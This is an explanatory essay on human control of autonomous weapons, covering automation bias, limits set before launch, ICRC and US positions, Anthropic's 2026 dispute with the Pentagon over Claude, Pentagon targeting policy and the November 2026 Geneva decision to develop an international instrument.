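A person can do more direct harm by ordering an attack despite contrary information from the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the Vincennes, who shot down an airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. Waiting for approval can also be fatal when a missile is seconds away, which is why armies already use automatic air defences.

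Better software can make the reviewer less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more errors of automation bias with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in every 1,000 recommendations, an officer approving 80 an hour would meet one mistake every twelve and a half hours on average. Few people would still be looking closely after approving hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

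One remedy is to have the officer record her own judgement before she sees the software's, as the participants in the experiment did. Two people could also review the target separately. Both methods make the check more independent, but they take time, and the army may have bought the software to save time.

### Judgement before the launch

Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments with Kahn and was a defence official in the Biden administration, thinks human judgement can come earlier. He told The Washington Post that American forces would use more advanced autonomous weapons only after commanders had decided on an attack and obtained legal approval. He said that under Pentagon policy the last point at which a person is responsible may shift, but "human responsibility never goes away".

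On this view, a commander might send a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in a particular valley for the next 30 minutes. Before launching it, she would find out whether civilians live there and how well the weapon recognises armoured vehicles, and judge whether destroying them is worth the expected harm. If she spent an hour on this, she would have thought much harder about the attack than an officer who approves 80 targets in an hour thinks about each one.

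Roff agrees that control does not require a person to approve every shot. She points out that nobody has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after releasing it, and she understands meaningful human control as the rules and procedures through which people govern the use of weapons. She argues that it would be perverse to prefer an unguided mortar that may do more harm simply because a person fired it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pressing the button has value in itself, but an autonomous weapon, unlike a mortar shell, can select a different person as its target after launch.

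The limits have to be tight, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that a civilian vehicle will enter the valley. The chance that at least one will enter within 24 hours is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%.

For a weapon that operates for one hour, it is 2%. The commander's judgement about the valley may be excellent at noon but useless by the next morning.

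She also needs to know how reliable the weapon is, and armed forces may not always collect that information. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all of the ten were weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, a commander who relies on old test results may not know that the enemy has since learned to fool the software.

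The moral objection is that nobody judges whether each particular person should be killed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in an advocacy paper that the user probably will not know whom the weapon will strike. A commander who decides that armoured vehicles in a valley are legitimate targets has not decided anything about a driver who climbs out of one with his hands up.

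How serious this is depends on the target. A tank is a military objective because of what it is and will usually still be one in half an hour, but a person can stop being a lawful target in a second by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC (2026) makes a similar point in a legal position paper and adds that autonomous weapons work from generalised descriptions of targets. Limits set in advance can therefore supply most of the situational judgement needed for an attack on tanks, but much less of what is needed for an attack on people.

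Rules that limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks do less to answer the objection about moral understanding, because tanks have crews. If it is wrong to kill a man when nobody has considered his particular death, it is hard to see why his sitting in a tank should make it acceptable. Defenders of the weapons can reply that artillery officers seldom consider each death either. Critics must then rely on the arguments about dignity and respect.

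### Which argument each side relies on

The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General object in principle to machines that target people, so better software would not remove their objection. In a joint appeal in 2023, they called such targeting a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The ICRC wants to ban only those autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people, its legal expert Laurent Gisel told reporters in August 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and exclude objects like bridges that become targets because of how an army uses them (ICRC, 2026). Besides its argument from principle, the ICRC also argues that mistakes are likely, warning in a working paper that anti-personnel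 weapons endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants. The risk of mistakes explains why the ICRC treats people and tanks differently better than the argument from principle does, since an attack on a tank can also kill its crew. If machines became excellent at recognising surrender, the ICRC would have to rely more heavily on principle.

The United States argues that human judgement is "often flawed". Its officials told the UN talks in 2026 that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate," according to The Spokesman-Review. This is a prediction about results, which evidence could support or refute. Precision alone would not establish it, because a precise strike can still hit the wrong person, as the cases of mistaken identity in Afghanistan show.

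Anthropic's refusal in 2026 also rested on a claim about performance. It asked for contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use Claude in any way it considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic sued after Hegseth tried to label it a supply chain risk and President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude.

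A more reliable model could remove this objection, and Anthropic's use of "yet" suggests that it would agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries that swarms of AI-powered drones could become an unbeatable army, a danger that better performance would increase. That worry is about who would control the weapons, not whether they understand killing.

Some officials instead appeal to competition. Britain is considering whether to drop its requirement that people always choose targets, and Semafor quotes a British official saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Competition could be a good military reason to build the weapons, but it is no reason to think that they would make fewer mistakes or that their killing would be unobjectionable.

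### The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva decision

The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is compatible with Horowitz's view because it does not mention approval of each attack.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline fell in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

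A targeting manual that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it is the clearest sign of where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the manual as anticipating "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates them. The manual adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

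Monitoring is a weaker check than approval. If the officer gets distracted, an attack that needs approval does not happen, but one that is only being monitored goes ahead. Monitoring is therefore much more vulnerable to the inattention that accurate software encourages.

The states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

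Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

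The experts could agree that human control is needed without agreeing on what it means. Roff argued in 2016 that "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" mean nearly the same thing. If she is right, a government that wants a person to approve every strike could sign a text containing either phrase, and so could a government that wants only limits set in advance.
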